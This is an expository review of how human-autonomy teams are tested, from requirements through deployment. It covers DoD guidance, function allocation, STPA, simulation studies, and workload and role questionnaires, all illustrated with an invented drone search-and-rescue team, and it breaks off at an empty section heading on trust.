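# Measuring Human-Autonomy Team Performance from Design to Deployment

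## Human-autonomy teams and how they are tested

A human-autonomy team is one or more people and one or more autonomous systems that pursue the same goal, affect the same situation and coordinate their actions. One example is a medic working with a search drone and a rescue robot. Many writers call this a "human-machine team". Test and evaluation means collecting evidence about a system in a planned way and judging what that evidence shows. Testers of an ordinary machine mostly want to know whether it does its job, but testers of a human-autonomy team also need to know whether the person understands what the machines are doing, who is responsible for what, whether the person can step in soon enough, and whether information reaches whoever needs it.

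US defence organisations have written much of the guidance on testing human-autonomy teams. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines autonomy as people delegating a task to a machine that can operate without external control. Artificial intelligence is one way to achieve this, but a vehicle that runs on complex hand-written rules, with no machine learning, can also count as autonomous.

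### Teammates and tools

Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) set three conditions for a human-machine team in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, a briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. The human and the machine must pursue the same goal, both must affect the current state of the problem, and they must coordinate their actions. A person and a machine that separately search different sections of a conflict zone are not a team, because their efforts are unconnected.

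A tool handles inputs rather than goals, needs direct instruction before it acts, and completes only its assigned functions. A hand-held thermal camera is a tool because someone points it and reads the picture. A drone is much closer to a teammate if it receives the goal of finding casualties, plans its own route, and alerts a person to what it detects.

The distinction between using a tool and working in a team changes what testers have to measure. Wojton and colleagues consider existing measures adequate for people using tools, but teams add complications. The person may not be able to see the model of the world that the machine's software relies on. The machine may control which messages go to whom. It may also set its own tasks or implicitly set tasks for the person. For example, a drone that flags a possible casualty gives its operator another task.

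Researchers disagree about whether machines deserve the word "teammate". According to a discussion post in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Human-AI-Robot Teaming Technical Group*, one side argues that these systems lack robust mental models and have little self-awareness, while the other points to search-and-rescue dogs, which work in teams with people despite lacking human cognition. The dispute matters little for testing, because the three conditions concern what the parties do, and testers can check them without settling what a machine understands. But the choice of definition does affect how much evidence counts. The literature review *Human–Autonomy Teaming* required the autonomous agent to have some self-government and its own role, and only 76 empirical articles qualified.

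### The running example

The example from here on is an invented team, and all its numbers are illustrative. After an earthquake, one operator at a ground station supervises four drones that search a damaged district for casualties. Each drone covers a one-square-kilometre sector. Its software plans the route, avoids obstacles and marks any spot where the thermal camera detects a possible person. The operator inspects the image of each marked spot and confirms or rejects it, and medics go only to confirmed locations. The operator can also redirect a drone, fly it by hand or order it home.

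In a test of this team, the organisers place ten heated mannequins in the rubble and record where each one lies. These locations are part of the ground truth, the recorded true state of the situation that testers use to score answers and actions.

### In, on and out of the loop

Testers classify human involvement by the person's role in the machine's cycle of decision and action. With a human in the loop, the system needs a person's approval to act. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person supervises and can intervene. The Department of Defense gives the example of someone who monitors a fleet of warehouse robots and can shut them down if something goes wrong. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no one can intervene.

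These labels fit individual tasks and moments better than whole systems. The drone operator is in the loop for confirming casualties and on the loop for route planning. If a drone loses its radio link and keeps searching, the operator is out of the loop until the link returns. The Department's guidebook describes a similar case, in which an autonomous vehicle drives itself on clear roads, pulls over when it detects a construction crew, signals a remote operator to steer it through the single open lane, and then resumes driving itself.

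Each such change involves a handover, the transfer of authority over a task between a person and an autonomous system, in either direction. The Department wants testers to examine handovers as a scenario unfolds, as well as what happens when an expected human intervention never comes. A test that covered only steady supervision of the four drones would miss the minute when the operator takes over one of them, which is probably when confusion about authority is most likely.

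### The stages of testing

Testers can start gathering evidence about a team before there is an aircraft to fly. Under US defence policy, developmental test work begins while engineers are still writing requirements, so that testers can check whether each key technical requirement is measurable, testable and achievable. For example, "The operator shall maintain good awareness" fails this check, but it would pass if rewritten as "The operator shall identify the drone with the least battery within ten seconds, in nine trials out of ten" (the thresholds are illustrative).

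Once prototypes or simulators exist, the contractor tests its own product. Government testers run developmental tests to find faults and check that the system meets requirements while it is still being built. Later, operational tests put representative users on representative missions in realistic conditions. For the drone team, those users would be rescue operators rather than the engineers who designed the screen, and they would be tested at the end of a long shift if that is how they will work in practice. After the system is fielded, testers check whether software updates, new missions or changes in the surroundings have altered the team's performance.

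The traditional programme runs these stages one after another. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a National Academies expert committee, describes that sequence as reasonable for deterministic systems, which respond the same way to the same input, but unsustainable for systems with embedded AI. Developers update such software constantly, and a seemingly small change can have unexpected effects on the people who work with it. The report calls for tests with users before each update, particularly when the update changes what the screen displays or how the system behaves. The Department's 2025 guidebook also recommends overlapping, continuous testing in place of discrete stages.

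The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires a programme's overall test plan to include a strategy for evaluating human-machine teaming, and requires operational testing to continue while the system is in use. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope, and whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature. If the drone operator gave orders through a chatbot built on a large language model, the manual's procedures would not cover the chatbot.

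### Constructs and measures

A construct is a quality that testers must infer because nobody can observe it directly. Situational awareness is an example, since a camera can record where an operator looks but not what the operator has understood. A measure is a defined procedure that turns observations into a number or a category. For example, testers might pause a simulation, ask the operator where each drone is, and count the correct answers. These questions are probes, which testers ask a team member during a task and score against ground truth. The National Academies committee uses "measure" for the scale and "metric" for the threshold on it that separates acceptable from unacceptable, but many other writers use "metric" for both.

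Reliability is the consistency of a measure across items, raters or repetitions. If two observers watch the same recording of a handover and give it nearly the same score, the scoring is reliable across raters. Validity is the degree to which a measure captures the intended construct. Software can count an operator's messages with perfect consistency, but the count may be a poor measure of collaboration because a confused operator may send more messages than one who understands the situation.

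Four constructs matter most for a human-autonomy team.

**Situational awareness** means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. Wojton and colleagues take this definition from Mica Endsley's 1995 work. The drone operator perceives that drone 2 has 20 per cent of its battery left, understands that this will not cover the rest of the sector, and projects a gap in the search within five minutes. An operator can succeed at the first step and fail at the others, so a measure that only checks whether someone read the battery display covers at most one of the three parts. For a team, the definition also includes how information spreads through the group.

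**Role clarity** is how well each team member knows who is responsible for what and who currently has authority. Suppose the operator takes manual control of drone 3 near a damaged tower and assumes the software will still avoid obstacles. If the designers decided otherwise, the drone may hit the tower even though both the operator and the software are working as intended. Wojton and colleagues pair role clarity with adaptability, the team's ability to notice when roles need to change and to change them.

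**Control** is the ability to direct, correct or stop the autonomous system in time to affect the outcome. In the missile defence example in the Department of Defense's guidebook, an incoming munition may arrive too soon for a human operator to respond effectively, and the operator may blindly trust the system or refuse to trust it at all. Such an operator is formally in the loop but has little control. Frequent intervention does not prove control either. Wojton and colleagues cite earlier research in which some intervention helped team performance and too much harmed it, an inverted-U relation. Testers can therefore learn little from a count of the operator's overrides until they know which ones the situation called for.

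**Collaboration** is exchanging information and fitting actions together toward the shared goal. If drone 1 finishes early and its software extends the search into drone 4's sector, good collaboration requires the operator to learn of the change and drone 4 to avoid searching the same ground again.

The National Academies committee found that researchers had extensively studied and validated measures of situational awareness and workload in earlier work on automation. It also found that newer measures of trust, people's mental models of AI systems and the quality of explanations had multiplied faster than researchers had established their reliability and validity. A trust score may therefore be much weaker evidence than an awareness score reported beside it.

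### Capability, interaction and performance

Wojton and colleagues sort the measures into three levels. Capability covers what the team brings to the test, interaction covers how its members work together during the mission, and performance covers the results. The table lists some of their team measures and applies each level to the drones.

| Level | Team measures | In the drone team |
|---|---|---|
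| Capability | Information flow, joint mission knowledge, role clarity and adaptability, command relationships | Operator and software work from the same sector boundaries and the same rule for confirming a casualty |
| Interaction | Situational awareness, accuracy of shared information, intervention, trust, shifts in roles and control, workload transfer | The operator notices a lost link and reassigns the sector |
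| Performance | Quality of decisions, task success, timeliness, efficiency | Casualties found and minutes taken |

The framework also has separate lists for the human and the machine, and Wojton and colleagues want the lists to correspond. Testers who assess a person's attention and judgement should also assess the machine's information processing and decision algorithms. They add that testers cannot predict how a team will perform from what they know about its individual members. For example, a fast operator and four accurate drones can still perform poorly as a team if alerts arrive in bursts that no one could handle.

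Their central argument is that mission outcomes alone cannot reveal a team's weaknesses. In two illustrative test missions, the drone team finds nine of the ten mannequins in 40 minutes, so both missions score 90 per cent. In the first, drone 3 loses its link and the operator sends drone 4 to cover the gap. In the second, drone 3 loses its link and hovers for six minutes without searching. The operator does not notice, but the ground the drone misses happens to be empty. Only interaction-level measures distinguish the two missions, and the second team will miss casualties if the same failure happens over ground where they are lying.

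This reasoning is hard to fault, since a single score can always hide offsetting errors and luck. Running more missions would help even out the luck, but tests with live crews are expensive and the dangerous situations are often rare. Wojton and colleagues make the stronger claim that their framework lets testers understand whether a team is effective in general, beyond the observed task. They support it with concepts from earlier research rather than with trials of the framework itself. By their own account, human-machine teams had never undergone test and evaluation when they wrote. Testers also still need to measure outcomes. If an operator with excellent awareness finds fewer casualties than the drones would find unaided, the design has not helped, and testers can discover this only by comparing the result with a baseline, which can be the person alone, the machine alone or an earlier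 version.

### What the Department of Defense recommends

The 2025 guidebook groups its methods for teams under three headings. Role clarity and control allocation methods set testable requirements for authority, responsibility and handover. Situational awareness measures cover perception, comprehension and projection in both human and autonomous members. Collaboration and communication measures show whether necessary information arrives in time and whether members keep to shared goals. For collaboration, the Department of Defense suggests measuring accuracy, response time and how well the team meets the commander's intent.

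It also advises testers to run controlled tests of how well people and machines signal their intentions through speech, gestures and visual indicators, and to vary the operator's stress, workload and fatigue. The emphasis shifts with the human's place in the loop:

- With a human in the loop, testers concentrate on the interface. The drone operator's screen must present each possible casualty well enough for an informed decision to confirm or reject it.
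- With a human on the loop, they test whether the system detects anomalies and raises an alert, and whether the person responds effectively. A prompt warning about drone 3 is of little use if the operator cannot tell which drone it concerns.
- With a human out of the loop, they test whether the system operates reliably and stays within the intent of the person who gave the order, for instance whether a drone without a link keeps to its sector.

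The aim is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how well the system performs in the current conditions. An operator with calibrated trust might accept the drones' detections at night but double-check them at noon, when sun-warmed rubble makes thermal cameras less reliable.

The Department's executive summary describes teaming models and measures for defence use as "not yet comprehensive or mature". In its chapter on challenges, the Department says that current measures rely on single-use test cases, which do not account for people and machines working as partners or settle how to measure a team's effectiveness. A score sheet that records whether the operator sent drone 2 to the school roof works for one scenario but does not show how the same team would manage a flood. The Department regards questionnaires about users' opinions as insufficient on their own, and warns that reaction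 time and accuracy may miss much of what a person contributes in a complex operation. Test instruments often reveal too little about an autonomous system's status, priorities and actions, so testers may not be able to reconstruct what the machine was doing when the person made a mistake.

The recommended methods require specialised staff and significant investment to validate their measures of awareness, role clarity and trust. They also assume that human responses generalise and that the system behaves stably. The Department concedes that either assumption may fail in stressful or fast-changing conditions, which matter most for a rescue team or a military unit.

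These admissions are in some tension with the advice to use "standardized metrics" for situational awareness and role clarity. The advice is practical for situational awareness, which has validated measures, but the Department names no instrument for role clarity. The three publications it lists for further help are about measuring situational awareness, communicating intent and measuring trust, and none has role clarity or control in its title.

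## Assigning roles and authority on paper

Testers cannot score an operator's knowledge of the team's roles until someone has defined those roles. Designers can define them on paper before any software is flight-tested, and testers can then check the definitions for gaps and contradictions with little effort. Testers can also use the paper record as the answer key for later questionnaires about roles.

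### Function allocation

Function allocation means deciding which team member, human or machine, does each task. A well-known approach dates from 1951, when Paul Fitts and colleagues compared what people do better with what machines do better. The comparison helps designers assign tasks, but it does not determine who may intervene or who is accountable for the result.

The analyst first lists the tasks, splitting them until a single party could carry out each one. "Fly the drone" is too coarse for the search team, because obstacle avoidance may work differently in automatic and manual flight. The analyst then writes down who performs each task, who may override that party, and who answers for the result. For the invented team, the table might look like this:

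| Task | Performs | May override | Answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the route within a sector | Drone software | Operator | Operator |
| Avoid obstacles in automatic flight | Drone software | Operator | Operator |
| Avoid obstacles in manual flight | Operator | Nobody | Operator |
| Mark possible casualties | Drone software | Operator | Operator |
| Confirm or reject a marked spot | Operator | Nobody | Operator |
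| Order a drone home | Operator | Nobody | Operator |
| Continue the search while the radio link is down | Drone software | Nobody | Operator |

The last column matters because one party can have the authority for a task while another has the responsibility. *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* (Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2015) defines authority as the requirement to execute a task, and responsibility as accountability for its outcome "in an organizational, regulatory and legal sense". When the two are mismatched, the responsible party has to find out what the other is doing, monitor it and perhaps intervene. A list of who performs each task omits this extra work.

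Four of the seven tasks in the table have a mismatch. This is normal when software does much of the work, because only people and organisations can be held accountable for it. In three of the four, the operator can at least watch the drone and step in. In the fourth, the radio link is down, and the operator is accountable for a drone they cannot see or stop.

An analyst could easily leave that task off the list, because the software continues the search without a message or command. *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* offers a partial remedy, which is to mark the points where a person or machine can choose between actions and the points where they identify the consequences of their decisions. Continuing to search without a link counts as such a choice, even if a programmer made it months earlier.

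### Measuring an allocation

*Measuring human-automation function allocation* (Pritchett, Kim and Feigh, 2014) develops measures for eight issues: workload, the stability of the work environment, mismatches between responsibility and authority, incoherent division of the work, automation that interrupts people, automation's boundary conditions, limits on people's freedom to adapt, and mission performance. Analysts can calculate the measures from a computer model of the work. Testers can later apply them to people in realistic simulators or real operations, so predictions and observations can use the same scale.

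The analyst measures mismatch mostly by counting the tasks with a mismatch and then the monitoring they create. With all four radio links working, the drone operator has three mismatched tasks to monitor on each of four drones, or twelve. Pritchett and colleagues advise reading the eight measures together because improving one can worsen another. If the operator drew every route by hand, one mismatch would disappear but the workload would rise.

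A count gives little information about timing. According to the companion paper *Modeling human-automation function allocation*, many important attributes of an allocation appear only in detailed simulation or actual operations. Ijtsma and colleagues therefore simulated three aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, with three flight crews and one air traffic controller. They combined five ways of dividing authority between air and ground with five ways of dividing responsibility, for 25 allocations. Whenever one party executed an action that another was responsible for, the program added a monitoring action for the responsible party.

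Giving the crews more authority reduced the controller's direct tasks. But each party's total load, including monitoring, depended more on who had responsibility than on who had authority. Air and ground had to exchange the most information for direct tasks when they shared authority about equally, because each side then needed information that the other had set. If the same pattern holds for the drones, automating route planning will reduce the operator's load less than the designers hope, as long as the operator is still responsible for the routes.

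The simulated crews and controller acted instantly and without error, and the responsible party checked every action. Ijtsma and colleagues chose these assumptions because better training cannot fix an allocation that overloads even a perfect controller. A real controller would check some actions and miss others, so the simulation is better at ranking allocations by the monitoring they demand than at predicting how much monitoring people would do.

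### Writing a handover as a requirement

"The operator is responsible for all four drones at all times" sounds like a clear rule, but the operator cannot follow it while a link is down, and no test could establish whether the operator had followed it. A testable handover requirement states what triggers the handover, how much time it may take, how the parties confirm it, and what happens if it fails. An illustrative requirement for a lost link has these parts:

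- Trigger: the drone has received no valid signal from the ground station for three seconds.
- Time allowed: within one more second, the software takes over all flight control, including obstacle avoidance, even if the operator was flying by hand.
- Confirmation: the operator's screen names the drone and marks its sector as unsupervised, and the operator acknowledges the alert within ten seconds.
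- Fallback: if the link stays down for a minute, the drone climbs to an agreed height and returns to the last place where it had a signal. If the operator does not acknowledge the alert, it goes to the rescue coordinator.

The responsibility column of the role table changes too. The operator is now responsible for acknowledging the alert and arranging cover for the sector. The organisation that approved the lost-link behaviour is responsible for what the drone does out of contact. A mismatch remains because the software still cannot be held responsible for anything, but the organisation can check the behaviour in advance, and nobody has to monitor a drone they cannot see.

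Testers could cut the link at unannounced moments in twenty trials. The design would pass if the drone did its part every time and the operator acknowledged the alert within ten seconds at least nineteen times (again, illustrative thresholds). Engineers can check the drone's part with software alone, but checking the operator's part has to wait for simulator trials with people, where activity logs can record the handover times.

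### Interdependence analysis

A role table names one performer for each task, which understates how much people and machines help each other. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) argue in *Coactive Design* that dividing up tasks cannot fully account for collaboration, because the parties often carry out a task jointly. A dependency between them is hard when one party cannot do the task without the other, and soft when help makes the work faster or more reliable. For example, a drone that warns its operator of approaching rain provides soft support.

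Johnson and colleagues' tool for finding these relationships is the interdependence analysis table. The analyst breaks the work into subtasks and lists the knowledge, skills and other capacities that each one needs. For every possible performer, the analyst then rates that party's ability to do the subtask and the other parties' ability to help. The ratings use four colours, which have different meanings for performers and supporters:

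| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the task | Can make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Can make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Must help for the task to succeed |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

The designers choose which of the possible relationships to support and write observability, predictability and directability requirements for each. Observability means that each party can see the relevant parts of the others' status and of what they know about the team, the task and the surroundings. Predictability means that each party's actions are regular enough for the others to rely on when planning their own. Directability means that the parties can influence one another's behaviour through commands, warnings or suggestions.

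For the subtask of judging whether a warm spot is a person, the drone software would be rated yellow as performer and the operator yellow as supporter. For observability, the operator needs the thermal image, its location and the time the drone took it. For predictability, the software must always wait for confirmation before it sends a location to the medics. For directability, a rejection must remove the mark, and the operator must be able to send the drone back for a second look. A tester can check all of these requirements against a sketch of the screen and a description of the software.

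Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which operators remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose. The team tried to automate the grasp by replaying recorded movements, but this failed repeatedly. The robot could not verify its own grasp, and the replay had removed the operator's chance to verify it. The team then restored observability and predictability by letting the operator step through the sequence and see each movement in advance, but any failure still meant starting again. The version that worked added directability by also letting the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

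The interdependence table had already shown that the robot could not check its grasp and was unreliable at positioning its hand, so this is a good example of what the method can catch. Johnson and colleagues' team finished first of 26 in the competition, scoring 52 against the runner-up's 39, but this is weaker evidence because the teams differed in many other ways, including how well their robots walked. Johnson and colleagues also concede that a creative designer could have developed the same features without the method.

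Analysts assign the colours by judgement, so two of them could reasonably disagree about whether a detector is yellow or orange. Researchers at the institute SRI have since replaced the manual process with a large language model and added simulation to search through many possible teams. In *Designing better human-machine teams*, they describe the outcome as more predictable than the standard method's, but more consistent ratings could still be wrong about what an operator can do.

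### Unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) works backwards from the losses that a team has to avoid. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, describe four steps:

1. Define the losses, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. For the drone team, one hazard is that a drone flies too close to a building or a person. Another is that rescuers treat ground as searched when no drone has covered it.
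2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back.
3. Examine each command for ways in which it could lead to a hazard. These are the unsafe control actions.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe control action, and why someone might give a safe command that the system then fails to carry out.

The diagram already helps the analyst find missing information. The analyst lists each controller's responsibilities, then what the controller must know to meet them, then the feedback that would provide this knowledge. In the handbook's aircraft example, the flight crew must disable the automatic braking unit if it malfunctions, so the crew needs feedback about faults in the unit.

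Leveson and Thomas warn that when two controllers act on the same process, each may make wrong assumptions about what the other is doing, and responsibility can become diffuse. Drone 3 has two such controllers, the operator and its own software. The lost-link requirement settles who flies when the signal disappears but does not say what happens when it returns. The analyst can examine the operator's command to resume manual flight in each of the four ways that a control action can be unsafe:

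- Not given when needed: the operator does not take control while the software holds the drone in the path of a rescue helicopter.
- Given when it causes a hazard: the operator takes control while the video from the drone is frozen.
- Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order: the operator takes control after the drone has come too close to a tower to stop.
- Stopped too soon or continued too long: the operator lets go of the controls before the software has resumed obstacle avoidance.

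A full entry includes the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. The context is essential because taking manual control is safe in most situations but dangerous in a few.

The fourth step is to look for causes. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, sorts them into four classes according to which part of the control loop goes wrong. The operator may choose badly despite having good information, the operator may act on bad information, a correct command may never reach the drone, or the drone may receive the command but fail to respond safely. Bad information is a likely cause in the case of the operator who lets go too soon. If the screen changes to "automatic" as soon as the operator presses the button, but the software needs two more seconds to resume obstacle avoidance, neither the operator nor the software is avoiding obstacles during those two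 seconds. A suitable requirement is that manual control stays active until the drone confirms that obstacle avoidance is on. Testers can check this by delaying the confirmation and watching which controls still work.

STPA tolerates some mistakes by the analyst. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an analyst who labels a command as feedback. The search for unsafe control actions will skip it, but the later search for faulty feedback should find the same danger. This does not help with anything the analyst leaves out of the diagram. An analyst who has never watched a rescue might not think of the helicopter. The finished analysis lists ways to fail but does not estimate how often operators would fail in each way.

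### The simulated minefield

A computer simulation can compare many divisions of work under the same conditions. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) simulates an uncrewed ground vehicle crossing a minefield. A drone scans the road ahead, and a person or an AI system classifies it as clear or not, with some level of confidence. A person or the AI then chooses which road to take. The AI works faster, but its accuracy varies widely with terrain, while the person is slower and more consistent. The person is also simulated, so no human operators took part.

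Singh and Szajnfarber call each division of tasks and control an architecture. They compared these architectures for classifying roads:

| Architecture | Who classifies the road |
|---|---|
| Human only | The person |
| AI only | The AI |
| Human-AI team | Either one, depending on which does better on that terrain |
| Human approver | The AI, but the person must approve and can reassign doubtful cases |
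| Human-along-the-loop | The AI, which passes doubtful cases to the person |
| AI-along-the-loop | The person, who can pass cases to the AI |
| AI-on-the-loop | The person, but the AI can override when it is more confident |

A separate set of architectures covered route choice. In some, the person selected or approved the route. In others, the person could veto the AI's choice or tell it to be more cautious or aggressive. Singh and Szajnfarber varied map size, terrain, mine density, and human and AI confidence. They measured crossing time, path length, mines hit, and false positives and false negatives in classification.

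Singh and Szajnfarber found that the performance of mixed teams did not fall between that of the person alone and the AI alone, although one might expect a mixed team to be faster than the person and safer than the AI. The architecture, the environment and their interaction all had statistically significant effects. Enlarging the map, while keeping the density of mines and the confidence the same, greatly changed how some architectures compared with the others. Testers therefore cannot assume that measuring the person alone and the AI alone gives the upper and lower limits of the team's performance.

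The simpler model in Singh and Szajnfarber's *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting* produced the intuitive result that a mixed team falls between AI alone and people alone. AI alone took 75.6 minutes on average and hit 0.26 mines. People alone took 212 minutes (137 in another part of the same presentation) and hit none. With a human approver, the AI took 101.8 minutes and hit none. Whether a mixed team falls between the two extremes can thus depend on which architectures and conditions the modeller includes.

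Singh and Szajnfarber gave a fuller account in *A Decade of AI and Systems Engineering* (2026), a magazine issue from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE). They combined seven ways of classifying roads with three ways of choosing them, for a total of 21 architectures, and ran 5,000 simulations per environment. Human accuracy ranged from 65 to 85 per cent across terrains and AI accuracy from 55 to 85 per cent. To imitate fatigue, they made the simulated person slightly less accurate, and more willing to rely on the AI, with each decision.

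As the maps grew, the human-only and human-approver architectures became riskier, while AI-only classification held steady. Human-only and AI-along-the-loop classification were the most robust to changes of terrain, and human-approver and human-along-the-loop were the most sensitive. The human-AI team coped fairly well with larger maps but lost its advantage when the whole map had one terrain, because the work could no longer be divided by terrain. The most robust architectures were not always the fastest or safest.

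The search team resembles the human-approver architecture, since the operator must confirm each casualty the software detects. The simulation gives testers a reason to try the team late in a long shift and over unfamiliar ground, especially before anyone adds more drones. It is weaker evidence of how much performance would fall, because Singh and Szajnfarber built fatigue into the model, which was bound to reduce the performance of architectures with many human decisions. The differences among mixed architectures are more informative, since some lost much less performance than others.

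The simulated person was also easier to work with than a real one because they were always available, never slowed down, and had confidence that exactly matched their accuracy. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning describe a "frustrating discrepancy" between the predictions of models of human-automation interaction and real life. They also cite a 1985 criticism that function allocation methods presumed that data on human performance existed. Singh and Szajnfarber likewise assumed the accuracy ranges in the minefield model, choosing them to represent steady people and brittle AI.

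The rules for trust are also assumptions, and they changed between versions. In the 2025 version, the human approver became more willing to accept the AI's answers after each correct one, and much less willing after the vehicle hit a mine. In the 2026 version, willingness simply grew with every decision the person made. Singh's dissertation, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, reports that some architectures were sensitive to changes in trust, so a modeller's guess about trust could change which architecture looks best. Singh recommends using such simulations to choose which architectures to test with people.

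## Questionnaires on roles, workload and trust

Once people take part in a test, the simplest way to learn about their roles, workload and trust is to ask them. Questionnaires directly measure feelings and beliefs that logs don't record, such as how hard a shift felt or whether the operator would want to work with the same drones again. Testers can use them as easily after a first trial with a rough prototype as after a field exercise.

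Operators report other matters less reliably. An operator who never noticed that drone 3 was hovering cannot report missing it, and memories change between the event and the questionnaire. Self-reports measure what people perceive, so testers need other evidence to check whether those perceptions are correct.

### Role ambiguity

Rizzo, House and Lirtzman published the best-known questionnaire on role clarity in *Role Conflict and Ambiguity in Complex Organizations* (1970), a study of ordinary workplaces. Six of its 14 statements concern role ambiguity, the opposite of role clarity. They cover whether respondents feel certain about their authority, have clear goals, divide their time properly, know their responsibilities, know what others expect of them, and have received a clear explanation of the work. The other eight concern role conflict, or incompatible demands on the same person. Respondents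 rate each statement on a seven-point scale from very false to very true.

All six statements about role clarity describe a comfortable state, while the statements about role conflict mostly describe a stressful one. Tracy and Johnson argued in 1981 that this difference in wording could partly explain why the two sets of answers look like separate constructs. A respondent who tends to agree with any statement would appear to have both very clear roles and severe role conflict.

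The scale also assumes that a job's responsibilities stay the same for months. The drone operator's responsibilities can change in seconds, when a link drops or the operator takes manual control, so testers would have to ask about particular tasks and moments. For example, the questionnaire could include the statement "I always knew whether I or the software was avoiding obstacles". It could also include "At some point I was unsure who had control of a drone", which is worded the other way to catch respondents who agree out of habit. The software cannot fill in a questionnaire, so testers have to compare its behaviour with the role table instead.

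*Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examines a widely used trust scale, warns that researchers can easily undermine a validated survey by altering its components. In the same way, a role scale with half its statements rewritten for drones is a new questionnaire, and the evidence for the 1970 version does not carry over to it.

### Cronbach's alpha

Researchers usually begin checking a new questionnaire with Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how strongly the answers to its items rise and fall together across respondents. For k items, the formula is:

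α = (k / (k − 1)) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is zero. If people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the total varies more and alpha moves towards 1. When all items have the same variance, or the analyst rescales them so that they do, alpha depends only on the number of items and their mean correlation r:

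α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For six items, as in the role ambiguity scale, and an illustrative mean correlation of 0.4, the formula gives (6 × 0.4) / (1 + 5 × 0.4) = 2.4 / 3 = 0.80. *Measuring successful cooperation in human-AI teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) follows the convention that values from 0.7 are acceptable, from 0.8 good and from 0.9 excellent.

Alpha also rises with the number of items. Forty items with a mean correlation of only 0.2 give an alpha of 0.91, which is rated "excellent" even though the items are only weakly related. Testers who compare a long scale with a short one should therefore compare the mean correlations as well as the alphas.

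A high alpha does not show that a questionnaire measures the intended construct. Suppose the software stops avoiding obstacles in manual flight, and several operators believe it still does. Confident operators agree with all six role statements and hesitant ones agree with none, so alpha is high. But some of the confident operators are wrong, and they are the most likely to fly into the tower. The scale has consistently measured confidence instead of role clarity, which requires correct knowledge. Testers can find the error only by asking factual questions and scoring the answers against the role table.

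A questionnaire may also be only partly validated. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2025), a technical report that catalogues team questionnaires for a human-AI testbed, includes a scale of social support within teams. Scores on the scale predicted good group outcomes, but it had not been validated against a similar measure of social support. It may therefore be useful for forecasting, though there is some doubt about what it measures.

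### Newer scales for human-AI teams

Researchers have recently started to write questionnaires for work with AI instead of adapting older ones. Attig and colleagues introduced the Perceived Cooperativity Scale, which is based on joint activity theory (how parties coordinate a shared task), and the Teaming Perception Scale, which is based on evolutionary theories of cooperation. They collected answers from 94 students who played Hanabi, a cooperative card game, under conditions that included human and software partners. They also surveyed 182 online participants who used a chatbot built on a large language model and 133 drivers of electric cars who used a trip planner.

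The new scales were checked for validity against existing ones, including a nine-item scale of how transparent, understandable and predictable a system seems. Its alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.92 across conditions. Reporting alpha for each condition is good practice because it describes a particular set of answers and can change with the respondents or the task. The variety of settings is a strength of the study, although none resembles a rescue with several moving machines and little time.

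*Do You Trust Me?* (2025) presents a scale of how far people feel an AI system trusts them. For example, an operator whose drones require a second confirmation of every command might well score low. The paper's two studies had 1,373 participants in total. The first concerned cooperation between people and vehicles and used exploratory factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that people answer in similar ways. The second extended the scenario to human-AI cooperation and used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether answers fit a grouping chosen in advance. The results supported the scale's structure and its ability to predict people's intentions towards AI agents.

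A fourth instrument, in *Leadership and Human–AI Collaboration*, covers several dimensions of collaboration, including the nature of the interaction, productivity and user acceptance. Alpha for these dimensions ranged from 0.76 to 0.88. The questions suit a staff survey better than a test of a rescue crew. None of these instruments focuses mainly on role clarity, so drone testers would still have to adapt the 1970 scale or write their own items.

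### Workload

The standard questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* describes the research behind it. Over several years, Hart and Staveland gathered ratings of ten workload-related factors from 16 experiments, with tasks ranging from simple mental and manual ones to supervisory control and aircraft simulation. The finished index has six factors. Operators rate each from 0 to 100, then choose which factor in each of the 15 possible pairs contributed more to their workload. A factor's weight is the number of times they choose it. The table shows illustrative answers from the drone operator.

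| Factor | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 |
| Performance (high means poor) | 40 | 2 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 |

Multiplying each rating by its weight, adding the results and dividing by 15 gives a workload of 66. Many testers skip the pairwise comparisons and take the plain average, which here is 52. It is lower mainly because it counts physical demand as much as mental demand, although the operator sits at a desk. Either method can work, but comparing designs requires using the same method for all of them.

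The index is most useful for comparisons, such as the same operators supervising four drones and then six, because no particular score separates safe from unsafe workload. Testers should also look at the separate ratings, since a rise in time pressure calls for a different remedy from a rise in frustration. Because operators give one set of ratings for a whole mission, the ratings can obscure a minute of overload during a handover if the rest of the half-hour was calm.

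### Trust

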